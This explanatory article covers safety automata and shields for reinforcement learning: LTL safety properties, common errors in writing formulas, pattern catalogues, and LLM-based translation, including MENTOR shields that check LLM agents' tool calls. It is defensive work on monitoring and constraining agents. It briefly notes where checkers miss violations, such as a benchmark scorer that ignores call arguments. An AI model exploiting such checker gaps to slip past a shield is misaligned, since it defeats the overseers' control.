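# Safety automata for reinforcement learning: translating from linear temporal logic or building directly

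## What is a safety automaton, and what does a learning agent need it for?

A safety automaton is a machine with finitely many states that tracks what a learning agent does, step by step, and enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks a safety rule. The idea comes from program verification, where computer scientists use such machines to check whether a program can ever do something forbidden. In reinforcement learning, engineers also use them to prevent violations. They combine the automaton with a model of the agent's environment and work out which actions could lead to a violation, before the agent has tried any of them.

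### Why a penalty is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The standard model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, A is a finite set of actions, P is the transition probability function and R is the reward function. At step t the agent observes the state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and returns a reward given by R. The agent looks for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

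The agent knows neither P nor R when training begins, so it has to try actions to learn what they do. A designer can attach a large negative reward to an outcome the agent should avoid, but the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) adds that the penalty doesn't guarantee safety later either, because an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best current knowledge may still pick an unsafe action.

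Alechina and Logan's lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* reproduces an experiment from that article. The agent steers a delivery drone through a grid in which a second drone tries to hit it, and every violation brings a negative reward. With the penalty alone, the agent kept colliding during training until it learned to stay clear. Another agent with the same rewards trained behind a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. It never collided, and it reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time. It learned faster partly because the shield handled the hardest part of the task, avoiding the other drone. The shield's design rules out collisions, provided that its model of the environment is right.

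A constrained MDP refines the penalty by giving every step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on the expected discounted cost. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explains why this limit is weaker than a requirement never to collide. The limit applies to an average over runs, so a single run may exceed it. Discounting also gives late violations little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision of cost 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total. One popular family of algorithms, which adjusts the weight of the cost during training, often violates the limit in the process.

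Designers often know a safety rule before training starts, in which case the agent doesn't have to discover it by breaking it. The designers do need a version of the rule that a program can evaluate at every step, such as a safety automaton.

### Labels and traces

The smallest unit of a rule is the proposition, a yes-or-no fact about one time step. Goodall and colleagues use a miniature Pac-Man game with two propositions: *ghost*, true when Pac-Man and the ghost occupy the same position, and *food*, true when Pac-Man picks up the food. A labelling function L assigns to each environment state a label, the set of propositions that hold in it. The game's four possible labels are ∅, {ghost}, {food} and {ghost, food}. The state also contains the position and direction of every figure, but the label omits these details, so two states with the same label are equivalent under the rule.

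Labels can also come from measurements. In the running example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank to save heating energy. Their safety rules distinguish only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Levels of 40 and 60 litres get the same label because the difference doesn't affect safety, though it may matter a great deal for the energy bill.

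A run of the agent produces a trace, the sequence of labels and actions from the first step onward. Textbook definitions often keep only the labels, as Katoen (2019) does in the lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties*. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues pair each label with the action of that step, because one of their rules concerns what the agent does with the valve. Traces are infinite by convention, so Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, extend a run that terminates by repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of infinite traces that a rule permits.

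### Rules that a finite run can break

A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be recognised after finitely many steps. Alpern and Schneider describe a violation as a "bad thing" that must be irremediable, meaning that nothing that happens afterwards can repair the trace. Formally, P is a safety property if and only if, for every trace σ outside P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ is in P. Those first i steps are called a bad prefix. The bad thing can be almost anything, as long as there is an identifiable point at which it occurs.

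The simplest safety properties are invariants. An invariant has a condition Φ, built from propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and it permits exactly the traces in which Φ holds at every step. For example, "the tank never runs dry" is an invariant, and a program can check it at each step by looking only at the current level. In a trace that violates an invariant, the shortest bad prefix consists of zero or more steps at which Φ holds, followed by one at which it fails.

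The other rule for the tank is that an opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds. If one step lasts one second, the sequence *close, open, close* breaks this rule, but *close, open, open, open, close* does not. Both sequences consist of the same two actions, so a condition that looks at one step at a time would have to accept both or reject both. The rule is still a safety property, because closing the valve early is a definite event that nothing can undo, but checking it requires memory of how long the valve has been open. Katoen gives a similar everyday example, in which a cash machine may pay out money only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Looking at the payment step alone, one can't tell whether the PIN came before it. The need for memory matters in practice because most provably safe methods for reinforcement learning, as Alechina and Logan note, assess an action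 using only the current state.

Some rules have no bad prefix. For example, "The package is eventually delivered" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as a property that some continuation of every finite beginning satisfies. However long the drone has been circling, it may still deliver the package later, so an observer can never declare the rule broken. Adding a deadline makes such a rule a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues give the example "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes", for which 30 minutes without arrival is a bad prefix.

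Safety properties therefore do little to ensure that a system achieves anything. Katoen remarks that doing nothing easily satisfies them, which is why verification pairs them with liveness properties. A learning agent can still violate a safety property by doing nothing, however, because its environment changes even when it does not act. If the agent leaves the valve closed while people go on drawing water, the tank runs dry. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually drives the agent towards its goal, and the safety rule only restricts how it gets there.

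### Four operators of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, is a compact notation for statements about traces. It adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For example, a drone that carries its package for two steps and has delivered it from the third step on produces the trace {carry} {carry} {delivered} {delivered} … An LTL formula refers to the first step of a trace unless a time operator shifts it.

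| Operator | Meaning | Value on this trace |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step | X carry is true, because of step two |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G carry is false, because of step three |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F delivered is true, because of step three |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | carry U delivered is true |

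The invariant for the tank is G(level > 0), and the rule of the Pac-Man game is G(¬ghost). Operators can also nest. The formula G(r ∨ X g), an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, holds on a trace if at every step either r is true or g is true one step later.

The "until" formula *carry U delivered* requires the drone to keep carrying its package until delivery, and also requires that delivery eventually happens. If the drone drops the package at step two, the trace begins {carry} ∅ and the formula is false whatever happens next. If the drone carries the package forever, the formula is also false, but no finite part of the trace is enough to establish this. Alpern and Schneider split "until" in the same way, into a safety part and a liveness part, and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A safety automaton can enforce the safety part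 but not the liveness part.

### The automaton itself

Formally, a safety automaton is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F):

- Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the initial state.
- Σ is the alphabet, the set of letters that can occur in a trace. A letter is a label, or a label together with an action.
- δ is the transition function. For every state and every letter it gives exactly one next state.
- F is the set of safe states, a subset of Q.

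The automaton's run on a trace σ₀σ₁σ₂… is the sequence of states q₀, q₁, q₂, …, where qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, σᵢ). The automaton accepts the trace if and only if every state in the run is in F. Because δ gives exactly one next state at each step, each trace has exactly one run, and a program can follow it during training with one table lookup per step.

The automaton rejects a trace if it visits even one state outside F, and later visits to safe states cannot reverse the rejection. Designers can therefore merge all states outside F into one error state that the automaton never leaves, without changing which traces it accepts. This error state corresponds to the irremediable bad thing in the definition of a safety property.

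For G(¬ghost), two states suffice, and Goodall and colleagues draw them as follows. In q₀, which is safe, the automaton stays put on every label without *ghost* and moves to the error state q₁ on every label with it. In q₁ it stays for ever. Suppose that Pac-Man walks one step, eats the food, runs into the ghost and then gets away from it:

| Label read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
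| ∅ | q₀ | q₀ |
| {food} | q₀ | q₀ |
| {ghost} | q₀ | q₁ (error) |
| ∅ | q₁ | q₁ (error) |

The first three labels are the shortest bad prefix of this trace. The last row shows why the error state has to be permanent. The ghost is gone, but that doesn't undo the earlier violation of a "never" rule.

Any invariant has an automaton of this form, with one state for no violation so far and one for the error. Rules that require memory need additional states. For the rule G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step", the same tutorial uses three. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ when it reads a label with a, and in q₁ the next label must contain b. If that label contains b without a, the automaton returns to q₀; with both, it stays in q₁; without b, it enters the error state. The label {a} therefore leads to the error state from q₁ but not from q₀, because the automaton's states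 record everything about the past that the rule depends on.

F means different things in different papers. Alshiekh and colleagues use it for the safe states, as does the definition above. Goodall and colleagues build the automaton to recognise bad prefixes, so their F contains the states that mean "violation detected". The two automata can have identical states and transitions, but a program written for one convention will treat safe behaviour as a violation if it is given an automaton that uses the other.

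### Three meanings of "unsafe state"

The phrase "unsafe state" can refer to three different objects, and each belongs to a different state space.

The automaton's error state records that a violation has already happened. That is enough to count violations or end an episode, but too late to prevent the violation.

A designer can express an invariant as a list of forbidden MDP states, because the current label is enough to determine whether the invariant is violated. For the tank, these are the states with less than 1 litre or more than 99. The valve rule depends on the valve's recent history and doesn't forbid any particular level or valve position, so a list of states can express it only if the designer first adds that history to the state.

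Whether a violation can be prevented depends on both the environment state and the automaton state. The product is the combined system of all pairs of these states. For prevention, a product state is unsafe if nothing the agent does from there can rule out a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. It has to brake long before the edge, while nothing bad has happened and all sensor readings are still normal.

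Their water tank example shows why the agent needs both the environment state and the automaton state. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Suppose the level is 97 litres and the valve is open. If it has been open for three seconds, the agent can close it and the level stops rising. If it has been open for only one second, it must stay open for two more, during which up to 4 more litres could flow in. The agent must then either risk an overflow or break the valve rule. The level, the label and the valve position are the same in both cases, and only the automaton state differs. The automaton state is not enough by itself either, because a valve that has just opened is no cause for concern at 50 litres.

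Even when a violation can no longer be ruled out, it may not happen. The tank at 97 litres will not overflow if someone draws enough hot water. Könighofer and colleagues call a state unsafe if it marks a violation, and dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it whatever the agent does. The product states that are not dangerous form the winning region, and a shield keeps the agent inside it.

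All of this assumes that someone has already produced the automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues take it as an input to their method and don't say how to produce it, except to note that algorithms exist for translating safety rules from LTL. For translation, a designer writes the rule as an LTL formula, and one of these algorithms produces the states and transitions. In direct construction, the designer specifies the automaton, or the list of unsafe states, without writing a formula.

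## How does a rule in plain language become one a machine can check?

Both routes start from an English sentence, and in both the designer must first decide which propositions the rule uses and how it counts time. A mistake at this stage ends up in the automaton, because a translation algorithm preserves any error in the formula, and a designer who draws the automaton by hand draws the rule as they understood it.

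Two rules from Alshiekh and colleagues show what the designer has to decide. In the first, a robot moves through a 9 by 9 grid with walls and four bombs, visiting coloured regions in a fixed order, and "must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps". In the second, the hot-water tank must never run dry or overflow, and its valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

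### Reading propositions off the environment

The bomb rule needs one proposition, b, which is true when the robot is on a bomb. A program can compute b from the robot's position and a list of bomb cells. Because b doesn't distinguish between the four bombs, it stays true when the robot moves directly from one bomb to another, and the steps on both count toward the same limit. To limit the time on each bomb separately, the designer would need propositions b₁ to b₄ and a copy of the rule for each. The choice between one proposition and four matters in this grid because the robot can only move north, south, east or west and has no action for standing still. It can spend several steps in a row on bombs only if bomb cells are adjacent or if it pushes against a wall, which a separate safety rule forbids.

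When the environment state is numeric, the designer also has to choose thresholds. In another experiment by the same authors, a car learns to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The learner receives the car's position and heading, while the shield receives only the side of the car on which a wall is nearer than 60 pixels. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so a quarter turn takes at least 12 steps and 36 pixels of travel. A threshold of 60 pixels leaves room for that turn, but a threshold of 10 would give the warning too late for a car heading straight at a wall.

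The information used to compute labels can also come from a source other than the agent's observations. In an experiment with the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent sees only the screen, while the program that computes the labels reads the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board from the simulator. Outside a simulator, designers rarely have such direct access, and without it the labels are only as reliable as the sensors or classifiers that produce them.

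### When does staying on a bomb begin?

Suppose the robot moves onto a bomb at step 5, is still there at steps 6 and 7, and is off it at step 8. Whether it has broken the rule depends on whether step 5, when it arrives, counts as part of its stay.

If it does, the robot has stayed for three steps, which is one too many. In LTL this stricter reading is

G¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb).

The formula G¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb) means that the robot may never be on a bomb for three steps in a row, so being on one at steps 5, 6 and 7 violates it. But if the step on which the robot arrives doesn't count as staying, only steps 6 and 7 count. The robot has then stayed for two steps, which the rule allows, and the formula needs one more term to become G¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb ∧ XXXb).

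| Consecutive steps with b | Arrival counts | Arrival doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | violation | allowed |
| 4 | violation | violation |

A designer who draws the automaton directly must also choose between the stricter and the looser reading. The stricter reading needs three safe states, for zero, one and two consecutive steps on a bomb, and the third b in a row leads to the error state. The looser reading needs four safe states. Anyone who has the automaton can find out which reading its designer chose by feeding it three labels with b in a row.

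Better wording removes the problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. One exercise was to translate "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row". The limit is given in states, so the question of arrival doesn't come up, and the formula is the stricter one with *Red* in place of b.

### The four parts of the water-tank formula

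Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank rule as four formulas joined by "and":

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry. |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows. |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | If the valve is open and then closed, it stays closed for two more steps. |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | If the valve is closed and then opened, it stays open for two more steps. |

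Here *open* and *close* describe the valve's setting during a whole step, and a step lasts one second. No single step shows that the setting has changed, so the last two parts compare a step with the one after it. If the valve is open at step i and closed at step i+1, the condition before the arrow is true at step i. Every X counts from there:

| Step | Term in the formula | Valve | Seconds closed by the end of the step |
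|---|---|---|---|
| i | open | open | 0 |
| i+1 | X close | closed | 1 |
| i+2 | XX close | closed | 2 |
| i+3 | XXX close | closed | 3 |
| i+4 | none | free to open again | |

Three seconds become "two more time steps" because the step in which the change shows up is already the first of the three. In the description of the experiments, the rule is worded differently: after each change of the valve's setting, three time steps must go by before the next one. This wording is ambiguous in the same way as the bomb example. If the step in which the change shows up counts as one of the three, the next change can come at i+4 at the earliest, as in the formula, but if only the steps after it count, the earliest is i+5.

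The formula detects a change by comparing a step with the one before it, so it cannot detect a change at the first step of a run. If the valve was closed before the run and the agent opens it at the first step, the formula lets the agent close it a second later. To make the rule hold from the start, a designer has to add a condition for the first step, such as open → (X open ∧ XX open).

The first two parts of the formula require level > 0 and level < 100, but the automaton reads only the labels "level < 1", "1 ≤ level ≤ 99" and "level > 99". In whole litres the two agree, because a level above 0 is at least 1 and a level below 100 is at most 99. They can disagree at fractional levels, which a real tank would pass through because its flow rates aren't limited to whole litres per second. At half a litre, for example, level > 0 holds, but the label is "level < 1", which stands for a dry tank.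 This mismatch is on the safe side, since the labels forbid slightly more than the formula. If the labels had wider safe limits than the formula, they would let violations through, and nothing in the automaton would reveal it.

### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman and colleagues began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and the audience didn't notice. Over two years they ran four rounds of surveys. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for each other, and the researchers picked the ones that produced the most revealing errors. The later rounds used these questions to test three skills: deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, explaining a formula in English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. Participants did worst at writing formulas, the skill a designer needs when translating an automaton from LTL.

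| Participants | Wrong explanations of a formula | Wrong formulas for a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers answered only two writing questions each, so their 28% comes from 58 answers. The students all came from one course at one university. All participants worked on abstract sentences about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, without the tools that might have exposed a mistake. Those tools would still miss an error that appears in both the formula and the system it describes, because a checker finds no conflict between them.

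The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which is serious and hard to spot in a safety rule. Without its G, the bomb formula becomes ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb), which covers only the first three steps of a run. The resulting automaton will never report a violation unless the robot starts the run on a bomb, so the agent will appear to behave perfectly in tests.

Other participants attached a correct condition to the wrong step. Several assumed that the part after an arrow applies to the next step, but it applies to the same step as the part before the arrow. A related mistake is easy to make with the valve formula. Someone who counts from the moment of closing might write (open ∧ X close) → (X close ∧ XX close), which requires two seconds instead of three because X close only repeats part of the condition.

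A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added five surveys with more than 3,000 answers. The share of written formulas that were wrong ranged from 21% to 66%. Students who had only read a textbook chapter had the highest error rate, but participants in a research symposium on temporal logic still got 34% wrong. One class of students had earlier answered 92% of the questions on ordinary LTL correctly, so high error rates are not inevitable.

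The follow-up also identified an error that its authors had not anticipated, which they call "Spreading X", in which people write XX φ when they mean that φ holds at both of the next two steps. Applied to the valve, the error turns "XX close ∧ XXX close" into "XXX close" alone, and likewise for opening. A valve that switches every second satisfies both mistaken formulas, because three steps after any *open* or *close* comes the other. The mistaken version therefore permits the fastest switching possible, although the rule was meant to protect the valve from wear.

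Learning agents often train in episodes that end, and here the choice between finite and infinite traces affects the valve rule. In the finite-trace version of LTL, X φ is false at the last step, because no next step exists. An agent that closes the valve just as the episode ends then violates XX close without having done anything wrong. Under the convention of repeating the last step forever, the valve stays closed and the formula holds. Writing the rule as a ban avoids the difficulty:

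G¬(open ∧ X close ∧ (XX open ∨ XXX open)).

This formula can fail only if the agent reopens the valve too early. Finite-trace LTL also has a "weak next" operator, which counts as true when there is no next step.

The English word "until" can also cause trouble. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare two sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor stops on arrival. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't suggest that the robot leaves as soon as it is charged. The LTL operator U has only the second, weaker meaning, so a designer who wants the motor to be off on arrival has to write on U (¬on ∧ dest) instead of on U dest.

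### Ready-made patterns

One remedy is to fill in a template instead of writing a formula from scratch. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of such templates, called specification patterns, based on examples from industry and research. Each pattern has slots for propositions. The absence pattern, G¬p, means that p never happens. The precedence pattern, ¬p W s, means that p doesn't happen before s. Its operator W, "weak until", works like U, "until", except that s need not ever occur, which makes W the safety part of U.

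The catalogue pairs each pattern with a scope, the stretch of the trace on which it applies. Suppose a cash machine may pay out only after a correct PIN. If the designer writes this rule as a precedence pattern over the whole trace, ¬pay W pin, it blocks payments only until the first customer enters a correct PIN, and then allows any number of payments to anyone. The designer has to restrict the pattern to the time between inserting a card and returning it, so that every customer needs a correct PIN.

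Patterns supply the outer frame of a formula, which is where the missing G usually belongs, but the designer still has to decide how to count. The bomb rule is an absence pattern, for example, and the designer must choose between three and four terms for p. The valve rule resembles the response pattern G(p → F s), "whenever p happens, s follows eventually", but that pattern isn't a safety property because F sets no deadline. Later catalogues are closer to robotics. Greenman and colleagues report that Claudio Menghi and co-authors derived patterns for robot missions from hundreds of requirements in natural language.

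### Translation by language models, and confirmation by users

Language models can also write the formula, as several systems from 2023 do. nl2spec, by Matthias Cosler and colleagues, lets the user correct the translation interactively. NL2LTL is a Python package for translating instructions, and Lang2LTL translates commands to robots in environments that are new to the system. Among the successors from 2025, one breaks a software requirement into a hierarchy of parts before translating it, and another, ConformalNL2LTL, adds a statistical guarantee on the correctness of its translations.

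A rule in plain language can have two legitimate readings, and even an accurate translator cannot determine which one the designer meant. Someone has to ask the designer, who may not be able to judge a formula by reading it. Prasad and colleagues therefore have users judge traces. Their method, Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout (PICK), starts with several candidate formulas. A language model can supply these, and a component that introduces typical misconceptions can add variants. For a pair of candidates, the program generates traces that satisfy one formula and violate the other, and the user classifies each trace as acceptable or not. The program eliminates candidates until one is left, or reports a problem if none survives.

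For the bomb rule, one question would be enough to choose between the two formulas. Every trace that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one, so the program only has to show a trace that satisfies just the looser one, such as ∅ {b} {b} {b} ∅ ∅ …, and ask whether the robot may do this. The user doesn't need to know LTL to answer.

In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL chose among formulas that participants in the earlier surveys had written. They needed a median of 13 classifications to choose one of nine candidates, 10 for seven and 8 for three. These numbers measure effort, and a user who misjudges a trace can still end up with the wrong formula. The method also takes the propositions as given. If the only proposition is b, no sequence of questions will reveal that the designer wanted to count the time on each bomb separately.

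### From a manual to checks on tool calls

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to agents built on language models. These agents act by calling tools, such as a function that books a flight, and a company may have a written manual for such tasks. MENTOR turns the manual into a shield that checks every tool call before it takes effect. In the paper's running example, the manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available.

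The first of these rules is a precedence pattern:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y).

The propositions include the origin x and the destination y, so that MENTOR tracks each route separately. Otherwise, a distance check for one city would allow bookings to every other city, and one short route would block flights on all routes. MENTOR also separates propositions about the proposed call, which it can evaluate beforehand, from those that depend on the call's result. A rule can block a booking but not a failed booking, because the failure is known only after the call. A solver checks conditions on numbers and text, such as the class of a seat, as separate constraints.

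The manual also contains duties, such as making the requested booking at some point. These are not safety rules on their own. MENTOR enforces them by blocking the call that ends the agent's work while any duty is unfulfilled. In the main experiments, it stopped blocking that call after 25 tool calls, so an agent could still finish with a duty unfulfilled.

Three language-model agents produce the specification. A translator writes the formulas and constraints. An evaluator, working from the manual, writes test traces and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then runs the specification on these traces and reports every disagreement with the evaluator's marks. The translator either revises its work or contests the mark, citing the manual, and an orchestrator resolves any remaining disputes. The paper acknowledges that agreement at the end doesn't prove the specification correct,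 especially where the manual is ambiguous. No human has to confirm the interpretation, and if the translator and evaluator misread a sentence in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error.

The quality of the translation depends on which model writes the specification, and the better model can differ between kinds of task. In one set of 47 tasks from company operations, an agent based on the small open-weight model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the specification, and on 34% when Claude Sonnet had. On retail tasks, the agent did better with Sonnet's specification (46%) than with Opus 5's (39%).

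Labeling mattered at least as much. Tasks and some tool results arrive as free text, so MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, to convert them into the facts that the formulas mention. One experiment changed only the labeler. In a domain called Sneaky Sasquatch, agents based on Qwen3 and Gemma 4 succeeded in all three attempts on about 80% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler. With open-weight labelers that had no special training, the figure was 2% to 9%, which is worse than these agents did without any shield. With a small open-weight labeler trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 60% to 68%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

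SOP-Bench, an existing benchmark, shows what happens when a checker doesn't receive the relevant information. Its scoring program checks the results of tool calls but not their arguments, so it can't detect violations of a rule about those arguments. Among the patient registration runs by an unshielded Qwen3 agent that the program scored as successful, 68% contained a registration whose inputs contradicted what the agent had just looked up.

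MENTOR helped most agents. The Qwen3 agent's success rate rose from 62% to 80% on the operations tasks, from 48% to 78% in Sneaky Sasquatch, from 31% to 53% in retail and from 46% to 75% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, gained between 2 and 12 percentage points in three of the domains and nothing on the airline tasks. A run counts as successful only if the agent completes the task and follows the manual, so the remaining failures include runs in which the agent broke no rule but didn't finish.

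In MENTOR, the language model writes formulas, and a conventional algorithm derives the states from them. Its competitor AgentSpec comes closer to direct construction because it enforces rules written in its own small language instead of LTL. A language model can write these rules from a few example cases. The Qwen3 agent succeeded in all five attempts on 26% of 43 operations tasks with AgentSpec rules, 58% with MENTOR and 28% with no guard. The comparison can't isolate the effect of LTL because MENTOR, unlike AgentSpec, also suggests a permitted call whenever it blocks one. Neither system has a language model write out the states and transitions of an automaton, so the experiment doesn't show how well language models would do that.

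## How is a temporal-logic formula translated into a safety automaton?

For each label the agent might produce next, a translation algorithm works out what the rest of the trace must satisfy for the formula to hold. Each distinct requirement becomes a state of the automaton, and a requirement that no trace can satisfy becomes the error state. The automaton captures the whole rule only if the formula describes a safety property, so designers usually use a part of LTL that can express only safety properties.

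### The safety fragment of LTL

The operators F and U cause the trouble, because they set no deadline. Banning them isn't enough, since negation can bring them back. For example, ¬G carry contains neither operator but means the same as F ¬carry. The definition of the safety fragment therefore starts from negation normal form, in which "not" stands only directly in front of propositions. To reach this form, one pushes each negation inward: ¬Gφ becomes F¬φ, ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ and, on infinite traces, ¬Xφ becomes X¬φ. An arrow hides a negation too, because φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. The stricter version of the bomb rule, G¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb), turns into

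G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b).

Authors disagree about which operators may appear in such a formula. Alechina and Logan allow only X and G. *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) also allows release (R). The formula φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. Weak until (W) would work equally well, because φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ R (φ ∨ ψ). G is a special case of both R and W.

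The wider fragment, with X and release, can express every safety property that LTL can. Edward Chang, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli proved this in 1992, but Cimatti and colleagues point out that the proof was only a sketch, and they give a complete one. They also note that some authors still presented the question as open in 2021. Their paper's abstract and introduction swap "until" and "release", so its formal definition is the one to rely on.

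Formulas built from X and G alone cannot express every safety property. Alechina and Logan call their narrower definition equivalent to the definition by bad prefixes, but they offer an intuition instead of a proof. The intuition supports one direction, that every formula built from X and G in negation normal form is a safety property. The converse fails because the cash-machine rule ¬pay W pin ("no payment before the first PIN") is a safety property that no such formula expresses.

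Let φ be any formula of the narrower kind, and let N be larger than the number of Xs in it. Suppose a machine endlessly repeats N idle steps, a PIN, N idle steps and a payment. Its trace satisfies the rule. Removing the first N idle steps and the PIN leaves a trace that starts with N idle steps and a payment, which violates the rule. Yet if φ holds on the full trace, it also holds on the shortened one. Anything that G requires at every step of the full trace also holds throughout the shortened trace, because the shortened trace is the end of the full one. And φ has too few Xs to reach the first PIN or payment from the start of either trace, so they reach only idle steps in both. Hence no formula of the narrower kind expresses the rule.

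The narrower fragment can express the bomb rule and the water-tank rule, but not MENTOR's rule that an agent must check the distance before it books. Helper propositions partly overcome this limit. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) uses a few of them to replace the release operator when deciding whether an agent can satisfy a rule against every possible environment.

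### Testing an arbitrary formula

A program can check in one pass whether a formula in negation normal form belongs to the safety fragment. Every formula in the fragment expresses a safety property, but some formulas outside it do too. For example, (¬pay U pin) ∨ G ¬pay fails the check because it contains U, even though it is the cash-machine rule with weak until rewritten using U and G.

The exact test is much harder, since deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, as Prasad Sistla showed in 1994. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi describe the test in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001), the standard reference on translating safety formulas. The test uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if some run on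 it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The program builds a Büchi automaton for the formula, deletes the states from which it can't accept any trace, and makes all remaining states accepting. The resulting automaton accepts every trace on which it never gets stuck. If the formula is a safety property, this automaton accepts the same traces as the original. For F delivered, it also accepts the trace of a drone that circles forever without delivering, so the program reports that the formula isn't a safety property.

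### Rewriting the formula after each step

The most transparent translation is formula progression. It takes a formula and one label, and returns the remainder, a formula that the trace must satisfy from the next step on. A few rules are enough:

| Formula | Remainder after reading a label |
|---|---|
| p | true if the label contains p, otherwise false |
| ¬p | false if the label contains p, otherwise true |
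| φ ∧ ψ | (remainder of φ) ∧ (remainder of ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | (remainder of φ) ∨ (remainder of ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | (remainder of φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ W ψ | (remainder of ψ) ∨ ((remainder of φ) ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

The rule for G, for example, rewrites "always φ" as "φ holds at the current step, and always φ holds from the next step." Kupferman and Vardi use equivalent rules, with release in place of weak until, to define the transitions of an automaton whose states are the subformulas of the formula being translated.

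Let φ be the stricter reading of the bomb rule, G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b). If the robot is not on a bomb at the first step, ¬b is true, so the whole disjunction is true. The formula that must hold from the next step is again φ, so the automaton stays in its initial state.

If the robot is on a bomb, ¬b becomes false, X¬b becomes ¬b, and XX¬b becomes X¬b. The remaining formula is φ ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b), or equivalently φ ∧ ¬(b ∧ Xb). This means that the robot must be off the bombs in at least one of the next two steps, and the original rule φ still applies.

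If the robot is on a bomb again at the next step, (¬b ∨ X¬b) becomes ¬b, and φ contributes another φ ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b). Since ¬b implies (¬b ∨ X¬b), the remainder simplifies to φ ∧ ¬b. A third consecutive step on a bomb makes ¬b false, and therefore the whole remainder false.

| State | Next state if the label lacks b | Next state if the label contains b |
|---|---|---|
| φ | φ | φ ∧ ¬(b ∧ Xb) |
| φ ∧ ¬(b ∧ Xb) | φ | φ ∧ ¬b |
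| φ ∧ ¬b | φ | false (error) |
| false (error) | false (error) | false (error) |

These are the three safe states and the error state that the stricter reading needs. The algorithm has no explicit instruction to count, but the remainders act as a counter because they record how many more steps in a row the robot may spend on bombs (two, one or none).

### Why remainders need simplifying

The table is finite only because equivalent remainders share a state, so a program must detect when two remainders are equivalent. Applied literally, the rules turn φ into (true ∨ ¬b ∨ X¬b) ∧ φ after a step off the bombs, and into a longer formula after each further such step. All these formulas mean φ, but a program that compared them symbol by symbol would create a new state at every step and never finish.

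Removing the constants "true" and "false" solves this for the bomb rule but not for every rule. For example, G(alarm → XG closed) means "once the alarm has sounded, the door stays closed from the next step on". Each further step with an alarm adds another copy of G closed to the remainder, so the program also has to delete duplicates.
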